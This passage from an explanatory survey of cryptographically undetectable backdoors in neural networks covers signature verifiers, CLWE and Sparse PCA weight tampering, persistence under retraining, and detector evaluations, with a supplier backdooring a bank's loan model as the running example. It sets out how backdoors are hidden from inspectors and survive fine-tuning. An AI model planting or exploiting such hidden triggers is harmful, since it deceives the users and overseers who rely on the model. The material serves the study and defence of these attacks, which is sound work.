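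A network would normally need many layers to carry out a long verification. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by having the key-holder include a record of every verification step in the signature. This makes the signature longer, but the network can check all the steps at once, so it needs only a fixed number of layers, however long the verification is.

They also describe a verifier with just four layers, based on lattice problems, which many cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers. The verification key is a list of matrices Aᵢ and target numbers tᵢ. A string of zeros and ones σ is a valid signature of the message m if

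m · Aᵢ · σ = tᵢ (mod q) for every i,

where "mod q" means that the arithmetic starts again from 0 on reaching q, as a clock does at 12. The first layer multiplies each bit of the message by each bit of the signature. The second combines the products and applies a sine function, which repeats at regular intervals just as the arithmetic does. The third tests whether each result is close enough to its target, and the fourth checks that all of them are. Allowing near misses does not weaken the scheme, because a forger cannot feasibly find even an approximate solution.

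Goldwasser and colleagues think this verifier would look more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable to someone who reads the weights. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues say that someone with this access could inspect the verification circuit. Hiding the circuit requires further techniques, such as the obfuscation in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*.

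Running a verifier inside a neural network also creates a problem that the original proof does not address. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Neural Cryptography* that cryptographers design their methods for bits, whereas neural networks calculate with real numbers. The AND unit, for example, should accept only 1 and 1, but it also accepts 2 and 0, because they also add up to 2. A verifier that let such values through might accept an input with no valid signature.

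Goldwasser and colleagues suggest converting each input value to a bit according to whether it is positive or negative. A network can do this exactly if it has units with a sharp threshold. Many modern networks use ReLU units, which output 0 for negative numbers and leave positive numbers unchanged. ReLU units can only approximate a sharp threshold with a steep slope, so some inputs will produce values between 0 and 1.

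*How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier talk on the same research at Real World Crypto 2025, reported a related attack on block ciphers, a common type of encryption. If a developer converts a block cipher into a neural network in the natural way, an attacker can break it in linear time, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. The attack does not carry over directly to signature verifiers because, unlike block ciphers, they contain no secret key. But a developer who builds a signature verifier out of network layers cannot assume that a security proof for the digital version still holds.

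A signature keeps outsiders from using the backdoor but does not prevent its removal. Once an attacker at level 4 has found the verifier, he can remove it by connecting the classifier directly to the output. Because the classifier never relied on the verifier, the model still gives the same answers on every ordinary application. He may also be able to disable the backdoor without changing the model. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that overwriting the part of each input where the signature would go has this effect.

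### Surviving further training

The bank might also damage the verifier by accident when it updates the classifier on this year's loans. Gradient descent calculates how much a tiny change to each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. It leaves a weight unchanged if a tiny change to that weight would not affect the error.

Most natural versions of the signature verifier survive when the bank trains the network by gradient descent. The bank cannot produce triggers, so its training data contain none, and the verifier rejects every example. If the verifier's last unit is a ReLU or a threshold unit, its output stays at exactly 0 when the weights change slightly. Gradient descent therefore updates the classifier without changing the verifier.

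Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that any network N with d layers has a counterpart N′ that gives the same answers, has d + 1 layers, is larger only by a constant factor, and is persistent for every error measure. A network with weights **w** is persistent for an error measure ℓ if ∇ℓ(**w**) = 0, which means that a tiny change to any single weight has no effect on the error.

To build N′, the trainer places three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes their majority vote. If all three copies output 1 and a change to one weight makes one of them output 0, the majority is still 1. The voting unit also tolerates small changes, because its threshold is 1.5 and any value between 0 and 3 would give the right result when the copies agree. Since changing any single weight leaves the output the same, gradient descent makes no adjustments.

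If Snoogle applied this method to the whole loan classifier, the bank could run its update for a month and find that no weight had changed, which would probably make it suspicious. Snoogle would do better to protect only the verifier.

The theorem covers changes made by gradient descent, which uses the effect of each weight separately. It does not cover deliberately altering two of the three copies, deleting the verifier, or using weight decay, a common training option that shrinks every weight a little at each step even if this doesn't reduce the error.

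Retraining from scratch also removes the backdoor, because the new network never contains a verifier. Training a new network to imitate the old one's answers removes it too, because the bank would be copying only answers to inputs without valid signatures, and those all come from the classifier.

### Watermarks, logins and leaks

Ngo and colleagues built working versions of the design for images, using two standard datasets: CIFAR-10, which has small images in 10 categories, and ImageNet, which has larger images in 1,000. Their verifier runs as a separate program beside the neural network, so it avoids the problem of doing cryptography with real numbers.

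The backdoor was first tested as an attack on ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. The trigger was a short message and its signature, hidden in the lowest bits of certain pixels. Without a valid signature, the backdoored model classified 92.29% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.26% for the clean model. With a valid signature, its accuracy fell to 0.80%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the backdoor forces a wrong answer. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%. A single wrong pixel was enough to stop the backdoor from opening.

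The checks can be slow. With Dilithium2 signatures on ImageNet, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running the classifier. The longer signatures did not fit into CIFAR-10 images.

Ngo and colleagues also weakened the design by having the signature cover only a short text and the image's correct label, whereas in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues it covers all the rest of the input. An outsider who saw one triggered image could copy the relevant pixel bits onto a different image, and the verifier would accept them. This would create a new trigger without forging a signature, and non-replicability should prevent outsiders from doing that.

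The same team adapted the verifier to three legitimate uses. For watermarking, which lets owners prove a model is theirs, they gave 100 images deliberately wrong labels that the model would return only with valid signatures. For user authentication, the model gave useful answers only to someone with the right key. For tracing leaks, they simulated 100 customers and gave each customer's copy of the model a different set of secret labels.

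| Use | What they measured | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Secret labels returned with valid signatures | 100% | 100% |
| | Secret labels returned without them | 14% | 0% |
| User authentication | Accuracy with the right key | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| | Accuracy with a wrong key | 9.91% | 0.09% |
| Tracing leaks | Match with the customer's own labels | 100% | 100% |
| | Average match with another customer's labels | 10.04% | 0.10% |

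Without the right key, the results are mostly close to guessing, which would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. In the leak-tracing test, the closest match with another customer's labels was 23% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, so the owner could still easily tell customers apart.

These figures apply only to outsiders with black-box access, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof that the watermark survives any change to the classifier assumes that nobody changes the verifier. In their example, a rival steals the model through malware or an insider and offers it as a competing service. If the rival has stolen the whole system, he can leave out the verifier. The watermark also disappears if he trains a new model to imitate the stolen one's answers.

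Another weakness of the login system is that users submit their secret signing key along with their images, and the system signs for them. Anyone who can monitor the system can steal the key, as they could a password. Users could avoid this by signing on their own devices and sending only the signature.

Signatures have the advantage that an owner can prove ownership repeatedly, signing a new message for each auditor without revealing the signing key. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a two-query ownership test for their own kind of backdoor. But in the test's simplest form, the owner must reveal the secret that opens the backdoor, so he can prove ownership only once before others can open it too.

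### The NIST simulator

Bajcsy and Bros of NIST built a web page where visitors can plant, open and defend against backdoors in small neural networks (*Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks*, 2024). The networks sort points on a flat surface into two colours and have at most eight layers of eight units.

The simulator uses a checksum instead of a real signature to keep the page fast. It adds up the character codes of the digits in a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by, for example, 256. If the remainder matches the secret key, the backdoor opens. With so few possible values, ordinary inputs can open it by accident. In one demonstration, setting the key to 113 flipped the colours of 13 unaltered test points. An outsider could also try every key in moments, so the simulator shows how a backdoor takes over the output but does not test the security of signatures.

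A second version puts the checksum inside the network's ReLU units. In one example, changing a point's horizontal position from −0.28759968 to −0.28759969 moved the output from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly −1. Changes this small need numbers with many digits, and Bajcsy and Bros note that hardware that stores numbers less precisely leaves less room for a trigger.

They also compared two ways of delivering the backdoor. In the first, the supplier trains a clean network, adds the checksum to its program code, and distributes the altered program, and this backdoor works. In the second, he trains the network with the checksum in place but distributes the weights with clean code. This backdoor fails because the network does not learn enough about the checksum during training to respond to it. A bank that loaded those weights into its own unmodified software would not have a working backdoor.

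## Backdoors hidden in random weights

An engineer who reads the weights may notice the signature verifier, because it is an extra part of the model. The second family of backdoors from Goldwasser and colleagues adds no parts. Snoogle uses exactly the architecture, data and training procedure that the bank asked for, and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. In a precedent from cryptography, Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in 2007 that Dual EC, a random-number generator in a NIST standard, could contain a backdoor.

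### A first layer that training never changes

The main construction applies to networks that use random Fourier features, a method Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the network's m units has its own list gᵢ of d random weights, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and a random shift bᵢ between 0 and 1. The unit multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩. It then adds the shift and takes a cosine:

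φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Because of the factor 2π, the cosine repeats whenever the sum inside the brackets grows by 1. The sum therefore works like the position of a clock hand, measured in full turns. The classifier's answer is the sign of a weighted total:

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x))

Training sets only the final weights w₁ to w_m, and the random weights gᵢ stay as they were drawn. With enough units, the method still learns about as well as some methods that need much more computation.

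Snoogle wants a secret list of numbers, the key k, that turns every clock hand half a turn when added to an input. Half a turn changes the sign of each cosine, which changes the sign of the total and so the answer. He therefore needs weights gᵢ that all have this relation to k but look like normally distributed random numbers to anyone without k.

### Continuous Learning With Errors

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang supplied such weights in 2021 with a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Someone picks a secret direction s in d-dimensional space and publishes many pairs (y, t). Each y is a list of d normal random numbers, and t depends on y and s:

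t = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

Here γ is a large scaling factor, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means only the fractional part remains. In a second version of the pairs, t is a random number between 0 and 1. The problem is to tell the two versions apart.

Anyone who knows s can do this by recomputing t. Without s it seems very hard, because the scaled value wraps round from 1 to 0 so often that averages and correlations don't help. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers assumes that no such algorithm exists.

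The backdoor uses only those lists y whose t lands close to ½. They lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to the secret direction, and researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Snoogle draws the weights gᵢ from these layers. The key k is the secret direction, suitably scaled, so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is a whole number plus a half for every unit, up to a tiny error. Adding the key to an input then gives

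φᵢ(x + k) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π⟨gᵢ, k⟩) ≈ −φᵢ(x)

Suppose one unit's hand is at 0.1 of a turn, where the cosine is 0.81, and ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is 3.5. Adding the key moves the hand to 3.6 turns, where the cosine is −0.81. The cosine changes sign in every unit, so the total also changes sign, whatever the final weights are. The backdoor therefore works for any training data and any method of choosing the final weights, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples. The exceptions are inputs whose total is so close to zero that the tiny errors matter, and Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training leaves none of these.

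The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor starts by supposing that a tester could tell backdoored networks from honest ones. Someone with random vectors of unknown origin could then use them as the first layer of a network, train the final weights, and give the network to the tester. The verdict would show whether the vectors came from the pancakes or from an ordinary normal distribution, but telling those apart is as hard as solving the lattice problem. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the tester has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. If the bank demands a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, Snoogle can supply a valid one for a backdoored network, unless the bank also certifies where the random numbers came from.

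Making the trigger less conspicuous weakens this guarantee. The designer keeps the change small by setting the key to zero in all but d^(1/c) positions, for a chosen constant c. For the 150,528 colour values in the bank's photograph, the key alters 388 values if c = 2 and about 20 if c = 4. The lattice problem behind the proof has only one dimension for each position the key alters, and an ordinary computer can easily solve lattice problems in 20 dimensions. The theorem describes what happens as the numbers grow and does not give a safe size.

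### The ReLU version

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for ReLU units. Each unit computes ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩). The network averages the m results and outputs yes if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only parameter that training sets.

This time Snoogle draws the weights from a normal distribution that is slightly wider along one secret direction s:

gᵢ ~ N(0, I + θssᵀ)

The symbol I stands for a variance of 1 in every direction, and θ is the extra variance along s, a direction that involves only a few of the d coordinates. To activate the backdoor, the key-holder adds λs, a multiple of s, to the input, which spreads the sums inside the units more widely. Since ReLU units output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones unchanged, a wider spread raises the average and pushes it over the threshold. The backdoor can only turn a no into a yes.

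Detecting such a direction in the weights is the Sparse PCA problem, which Choudhary and colleagues later used to hide backdoors in trained image models. The problem is hard if a conjecture about another problem, called planted clique, is true. Suppose that among 10,000 people, any two know each other with probability one half. Someone may have secretly picked well under 100 of them and introduced them all to one another. As far as anyone knows, no efficient method can reliably tell whether this has happened.

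The proof that the ReLU backdoor works is only a sketch, and its own formulas suggest that the key gives its holder little advantage. With θ = 1, λ = 2 and an input of length 1 (the length the sketch assumes), an ordinary input produces an average of about 0.40, so the threshold must be near 0.40 for the network ever to give a positive answer on ordinary inputs. Adding the key raises the average to about 1.20. But adding a random vector of the same length as the key raises it to about 0.89, and tripling every number in the input, which an outsider can do without the key, also raises it to 1.20.

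### What one customer can learn by subtraction

In both versions, the trigger is the original input plus a fixed secret. A profile-cleaning customer who has his application from before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the secret. He can then clean his neighbour's application or sell the service in competition with Snoogle. The signature design is non-replicable, so it does not have this weakness. The customer would learn only a signature that is valid for his own application.

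So the tampered weights are harder to detect than the signature verifier, but their key is much easier to steal. Anyone who sees a single before-and-after pair can use the backdoor from then on, because the key is fixed in the weights and Snoogle cannot change it without supplying a new model.

Repeated use may also expose the key-holder. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that if the bank keeps its input logs, the same offset could show up in many otherwise unrelated applications. The proof of undetectability does not cover this because it concerns the model, not records of its use. The paper's tests are also limited. They compare fixed sets of clean inputs and do not include a tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

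### Backdoor strength

An outsider may not need the key at all, which is why backdoor strength matters. Bogdanov and colleagues define it through collisions, which are pairs of different inputs that a model maps to almost the same output. Two inputs x and x′ are δ-colliding for a model M if the distance between the outputs, ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖, is at most δ. Collisions are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, since the inputs differ but the outputs hardly do. If the backdoor key is a vector z that the key-holder adds to an input, the backdoor strength is

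strength = (smallest ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ that any efficient outsider can find) ÷ (largest ‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ over all inputs x)

The comparison favours the outsider, who may choose any pair of inputs, while the key-holder must succeed on every input and is judged on the worst result. If the outsider's best pair of outputs is 0.5 apart and the key-holder's worst pair is 0.001 apart, the strength is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500. A strength of 1 or below means the key gives no advantage.

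Bogdanov and colleagues say that the CLWE design of 2022 has a strength of less than 1, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this. Since the key in that design is meant to flip the decision, this means that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They do not set out the attack, but a rough calculation suggests why one exists. The key has a length of at least 2, and a random vector of length 2 typically moves each clock hand by about two full turns, leaving it pointing in an essentially random direction. The weighted total is then about as likely to be negative as positive. An applicant who can only submit applications could add random vectors of the key's length and expect about half of them to flip the decision. The chance that ten in a row would fail is about one in a thousand. Someone who can read the weights can do better by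 calculating which small change moves the total fastest.

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues expected the opposite. They wrote that the key changes an input by about d^ε, for some small ε, far less than the roughly √d that a natural adversarial example needs. But the general results they cite show only that the nearest misclassified input is within a distance of roughly √d, so it could be much nearer. In a network of random cosines, nearer ones seem to be common.

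For an owner who wants exclusive access, this is a more basic failure than the leak through subtraction. Keeping every trigger private does not help him if strangers can get the same effect without the key. The proof of undetectability still holds, but it guarantees only that nobody can find out whether Snoogle planted anything. It does not rule out other easy ways to flip the bank's decisions.

### Three constraints on the network

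Bogdanov and colleagues then built a backdoor whose strength they could prove. Like the 2022 designs, it changes only the random numbers in the first layer. It works for networks of any depth that meet three constraints.

1. The first layer is a fixed table of normal random weights, with m rows and n columns, that turns n input numbers into a smaller number m. Training does not change it. Engineers use such layers because random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs, a fact known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.
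2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. For some fixed α and β, two points at a distance r must end up between αr and βr apart. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz, and the ratio β/α is its distortion.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image.

The security proof depends on the second constraint. If the later layers cannot map distant points close together, every collision must come from the first layer, where finding one means solving a known, difficult mathematical problem. But the constraint also excludes most classifiers, because a network that outputs one of ten categories, or a loan decision, has to compress its data. The theorem suits networks that produce an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input, which lets a computer compare inputs by the distance between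 their lists.

### How the first layer hides a vector

The key is a list z of n entries, each chosen at random to be +1 or −1. The trainer draws each row of the first layer so that multiplying its weights by the matching entries of z and adding the results gives nearly 0. For example, with n = 4, let z be (+1, −1, +1, −1) and let an ordinary random row be (0.80, 0.30, −0.50, 0.60). The sum is 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.60. Adding 0.15 to each weight where z is +1 and subtracting 0.15 where z is −1 changes the row to (0.95, 0.15, −0.35, 0.45), and the sum becomes 0. The change to each weight shrinks as the row gets longer. With 784 inputs, a typical weight has a size of about 1 and moves by about 0.04.

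If A is the whole first layer, then Az is close to zero, so A(x + z) is almost the same as Ax for every input x. The later layers receive two nearly identical lists of numbers and give nearly identical outputs.

An outsider who found a collision of comparable quality would have two inputs x₁ and x₂ whose difference is a list of small whole numbers and for which A(x₁ − x₂) is almost zero. Earlier research shows that efficiently finding such a list for a random table, even with access to all the weights, would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

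The planting leaves so little trace because honest tables contain such vectors too. There are 2ⁿ possible vectors of +1s and −1s, and each has a small chance of nearly cancelling against all m rows. As long as the trainer does not require sums much closer to zero than about 2^(−n/m), relative to their usual size, an honest table almost certainly has at least one suitable vector, though nobody can find it. Tampering makes a table more likely in exact proportion to its number of suitable vectors. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies very little from one random table to the next, so tampered tables follow almost the same distribution as honest ones.

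### From efficient tests to any test

Their main theorem gives two bounds, in which β now stands for the distortion of the later layers:

- No test can tell a backdoored model from an honest one with an advantage greater than roughly √(m/n), however much computing power it uses.
- The backdoor strength is at least roughly 2^(n/m) ÷ (√(nm) · β), under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Both bounds improve as the compression ratio n/m grows. The table gives the main term of each and omits hidden factors. The last column shows how often the best possible tester could correctly judge whether a model is backdoored, given an even chance that it is.

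| Compression ratio n/m | Strength term 2^(n/m) | Detection bound √(m/n) | Best tester is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.22 | 61% |
| 10,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | 0.01 | 50.5% |

The first bound covers every test, whereas the proofs of 2022 cover only efficient ones. If someone discovered a fast method for lattice problems tomorrow, testers could detect the CLWE backdoor, but the limit on detecting this one would not move. (Its strength would collapse, since outsiders could then find collisions as well.)

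The guarantee is weaker in how fast a tester's advantage shrinks. In the 2022 designs, the advantage shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length. Here it shrinks only as fast as √(m/n), and Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that nearly reaches this limit. The test adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In an honest table the total is close to mn, with random fluctuations of about √(2mn), and planting the backdoor lowers it by about m. With n = 10,000 inputs and m = 500 rows, the honest total is about 5,000,000, the fluctuation is about 3,200, and planting the backdoor removes about 500. A bank that applied this test to one model would be correct about 53% of the time. But a regulator who could examine 1,000 models, each with its own freshly planted table, could average the totals and see the shortfall clearly.

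Other factors also reduce the strength bound. For the same 10,000 inputs and 500 rows, the compression ratio is 20 and √(nm) is about 2,200, so a strength of about a million drops to about 470 before any distortion. The network in Bogdanov and colleagues' proof uses Leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers, usually by a factor of 100, instead of replacing them with zero. Each layer of these units can divide the guaranteed strength by 100, so two layers can reduce it to about 0.05, which is too low for the theorem to guarantee anything. The compression ratio has to rise by almost 7 to offset each layer.

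At a ratio of 10,000 inputs per row this drawback hardly matters, but such a network would be unusual. With 100 rows in its first layer, it would need a million inputs. The trainer's number format would also limit the strength, because sums that close to zero require weights with thousands of binary digits, and most models store only 16 or 32 per weight.

### Boots and search algorithms

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network turned the 784 pixels of each picture into 256 numbers and then into an embedding. A simple classifier using the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allowed useful learning. In the example they show, an ankle boot's embedding was much closer to that of its backdoored version than to that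 of another ankle boot.

The key changes every pixel, but pure black and pure white pixels are already at the ends of the allowed range. The team made the pictures greyer to leave room for the changes, and accuracy fell to about 86.5%.

Experiments on a single layer with 100 inputs also compared the planted vector with the best an outsider could find. With 30 rows, the planted vector gave a result of 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.13, about 400 million times larger. With 10 rows, the ratio was about 190 million. A fourth method, the LLL algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, recovers the planted vector if the trainer makes the sums too small. In tests with up to 50 inputs, it failed as long as the trainer kept the sums above a certain limit.

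These gaps are far larger than the theorem predicts for such low compression ratios, because the trainer asked for sums much closer to zero than any that an honest table of that size would contain. The first bound therefore does not cover these experiments. A tester with unlimited time could search all the possible vectors, find the planted one, and know that it could not be there by chance. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they have not proved it. The rows of one tampered table did pass a standard check for normal random numbers. At realistic sizes, the design has so far had either a proved limit on detection or a very large measured strength, but not both.

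A collision also gives the key-holder only limited control. He can make the model treat an altered picture as the original, which could produce false matches or hide real differences. He cannot choose the output, so he could not make a model approve a loan or switch into maintenance mode. Whether a similar construction could give him more control is an open question.

As in 2022, anyone who obtains both x and x + z can find the key by subtracting one from the other. Under the definition of strength, the outsider has the full model but no triggers, so the theorem holds at level 3 only if the outsider has never seen the backdoor in use.

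### Proving who trained a model

An honest trainer can use the same secret to prove authorship. In the basic version, the proof is the vector z, which anyone can check by running the model on z and on an input of all zeros and seeing whether the outputs are unusually close. The true trainer always passes this test, and nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes, even after reading every weight. Planting the secret hardly changes the distribution of models, so it barely reduces accuracy.

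The trainer can use z as proof only once, because after it is published anyone can present it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest combining the check with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing why. The trainer would prove that he knows a vector that passes without revealing the vector. He could do this as often as he liked, and earlier proofs would not help an impostor make a new one. Zero-knowledge proofs about general computations are slow, but this one concerns only two runs of a model, so Bogdanov and colleagues expect it could be made practical. It would also remove the subtraction problem for this use, since the owner would never have to show a trigger.

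The theorem covers the model as the trainer released it. A thief at level 4 could apply the same small correction to the first layer of his stolen copy, using his own vector, and then pass the test himself. His correction would barely affect the model's ordinary outputs, but the sums for the original vector would no longer be close to zero, so the true trainer's proof could fail on that copy.

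## Hidden backdoors in image classifiers and language models

The backdoors hidden in random weights need a layer of random numbers that training never changes. Most networks in use have no such layer, because training adjusts all their weights. Undetectability is hard even to define for these networks, since a proof has to compare the backdoored model with an honest one. The distribution from which an honest trainer would draw random weights is known, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces.

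Researchers have tried three ways to get around this. Choudhary and colleagues add random noise to a trained image classifier and use the noisy copy as the honest model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, strengthen a pattern that the network has already learned and conjecture that nobody can detect the change. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* proposes scrambling the whole network, whether or not it has a backdoor.

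### A secret direction under a layer of noise

An image classifier usually has two parts. An encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and one or more final layers turn that list into a score for each category. The highest score wins. Choudhary and colleagues leave the encoder alone and change only the final layers, where each unit has its own column of weights w. For some of the units, they replace that column with

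w̃ = w + η + ξs

Here η is random noise spread evenly over the whole column. The secret direction s involves only a few of the column's weights, and the random number ξ sets how far this column moves along s. The trigger is a faint pattern, the same for every picture, that changes no colour value by more than 24 out of 255. It shifts the encoder's output along s, and the altered weights turn that shift into a high score for the target category. The encoder's output for an ordinary picture has only a small component along s, so in theory the altered columns produce much the same scores as before.

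The honest model in the proof has the noise but not the secret direction:

w′ = w + η

Suppose an inspector knows even the original weights w. He can subtract them from the weights he received and divide by the standard deviation of the noise. The result is either pure noise or noise with extra variance along one unknown direction, and telling these apart is the Sparse PCA problem. The extra variance, θ, is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of the noise.

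As with the random Fourier features, an efficient detector could be used to solve the underlying problem, in this case Sparse PCA, by adding the numbers from a Sparse PCA problem to a classifier's weights and testing the result. When a network has several altered layers, the proof uses a sequence of models, each with one more backdoored layer than the one before. A detector that can distinguish the first model from the last must also be able to distinguish some adjacent pair, which differs in only one layer.

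This guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures because it doesn't specify how fast a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. The planted clique conjecture behind it doesn't specify a rate either, and some Sparse PCA algorithms already run faster than exhaustive search, though still too slowly to count as efficient. The theorem therefore gives no numerical limit on a detector's advantage for a real layer of, say, 512 inputs.

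### Is a noised model a fair comparison?

Eggen and colleagues object that the honest model in this proof is a copy of the original classifier with artificial noise in its weights. Ordinary training does not produce such models.

Choudhary and colleagues defend the choice by pointing to their definition, under which whether a model has a backdoor depends only on the answers it gives. If the noise changes none of the classifier's answers, the noised copy is as clean as the original, and any sound detector must pass it. A detector that cannot distinguish the noised copy from the backdoored model must then either miss the backdoor or flag a clean model. Nobody releases noised models, but this does not affect the argument, because even a contrived counterexample refutes a general claim.

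The argument holds only if the noise is small. An answer stays the same if the noise moves every score by less than half the gap between the top two. If a picture of a ship scores 9 for "ship" and 5 for "truck", the noise can change the answer only if it moves at least one score by 2 or more. The lemma excludes pictures with a very narrow gap. In tests, the noised copies gave the same answer as the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of pictures, depending on the network and the dataset.

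The defence works as an argument about detectors in general, but it does not show whether the bank's model looks like one an honest supplier would deliver, which is what the bank wants to know. If honest suppliers don't add noise, the bank can treat any noise as suspicious. It would sometimes be wrong about a clean model with noisy weights, but it would hardly ever receive one. The proof does not address whether the bank could recognise the noise without the original weights.

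Eggen and colleagues also point out that the proof assumes ReLU units, whereas many newer networks use smoother ones. This objection is weaker, because the assumption mainly serves to show that the trigger's effect persists from one altered layer to the next, and two of the three networks that Choudhary and colleagues tested have only one altered layer.

### Nine tests on standard classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues tested the backdoor on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 categories). The table gives averages over ten runs.

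| Pictures | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Triggers that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
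| | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The ViT lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, but the other two networks lost between 5.9 and 9.1. On traffic signs, the trigger's success rate also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. A key-holder would have to test each copy before relying on such a backdoor.

The team then ran three detectors on backdoored models and on noised copies without the backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger in the picture, FeatureRE searches the network's internal representations, and UNICORN searches both. The team scored each detector by the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models and the share of backdoor-free copies that it flagged. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score about 0. The average score was 0.12.

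The results behind that average vary somewhat. FeatureRE scored 0.01 because it flagged nearly every model in some tests and none in the others. Neural Cleanse flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones in four of the nine tests. UNICORN did better, scoring 0.50 in two tests. On ResNet-18 with house numbers, it flagged nine of the ten backdoored models and four of the ten clean ones. With only ten models of each kind per test, small differences could easily be due to chance.

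### Do the tested models meet the proof's conditions?

Measuring accuracy may be a much simpler way to detect the backdoor. Noise alone lowered accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point, while noise plus the backdoor lowered it by up to 9.1 points. An inspector who knew the original ResNet-18's accuracy could often tell a model with only noise from a backdoored one by running each on labelled pictures. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as networks grow ever wider, but the two kinds of model were not indistinguishable at the sizes tested.

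The strength of the planted signal points the same way. The theorem requires θ to be much smaller than

k√(log d / t)

where d is the number of weights in a column, k is the number of them that the secret direction involves, and t is the number of altered columns. For ResNet-18, with d = 512, k = 22 and t = 10, this comes to about 17. According to the figures that Choudhary and colleagues report, θ was between about 9,000 and 26,000. They call this compatible with the theorem because θ does not grow faster than k from one network to another. However, the theorem needs θ to become negligible compared with the threshold, and staying in proportion to it is not enough.

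Anyone with the original weights could easily find a signal this strong. The noise in one ResNet-18 column adds up to about 512 times the noise variance, and the secret direction adds at least 9,000 times the noise variance on average, so about 95% of the change would lie along a single direction. A customer who downloads a model does not normally have the original weights, which helps to explain how the backdoor could get past three detectors without meeting the conditions of the proof.

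The team also tested whether the backdoor would survive further training of the final layers on a few hundred clean pictures, for 20 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in the ConvNet and the ViT. In ResNet-18, its success rate fell from 93.5% to 40.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 3.1% on house numbers. Accuracy on ordinary pictures recovered much faster than the trigger weakened. A single pass brought the ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% back to 79.1%, so a customer might conclude that they had repaired the model while the backdoor still worked.

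Outsiders could use this backdoor even if it were proven undetectable. The key-holder adds the same pattern to every picture, so anyone who sees one picture both with and without the pattern can recover it, as in the random-weight designs. Choudhary and colleagues did not measure backdoor strength, so it is also unclear how much better the key-holder's pattern works than one an outsider could compute from the weights.

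### Directions the network has already learned

When a network has learned to tell deer from horses, the lists of numbers that one of its last layers produces for deer tend to lie on one side of a boundary, and those for horses on the other. Researchers call the direction straight across this boundary, from deer to horse, a concept activation vector. Eggen and colleagues use a simplified version of this vector as the backdoor key. They make the weights near the output respond more strongly along this direction, without changing the network's structure. The trigger is a faint pattern that pushes deer across the boundary.

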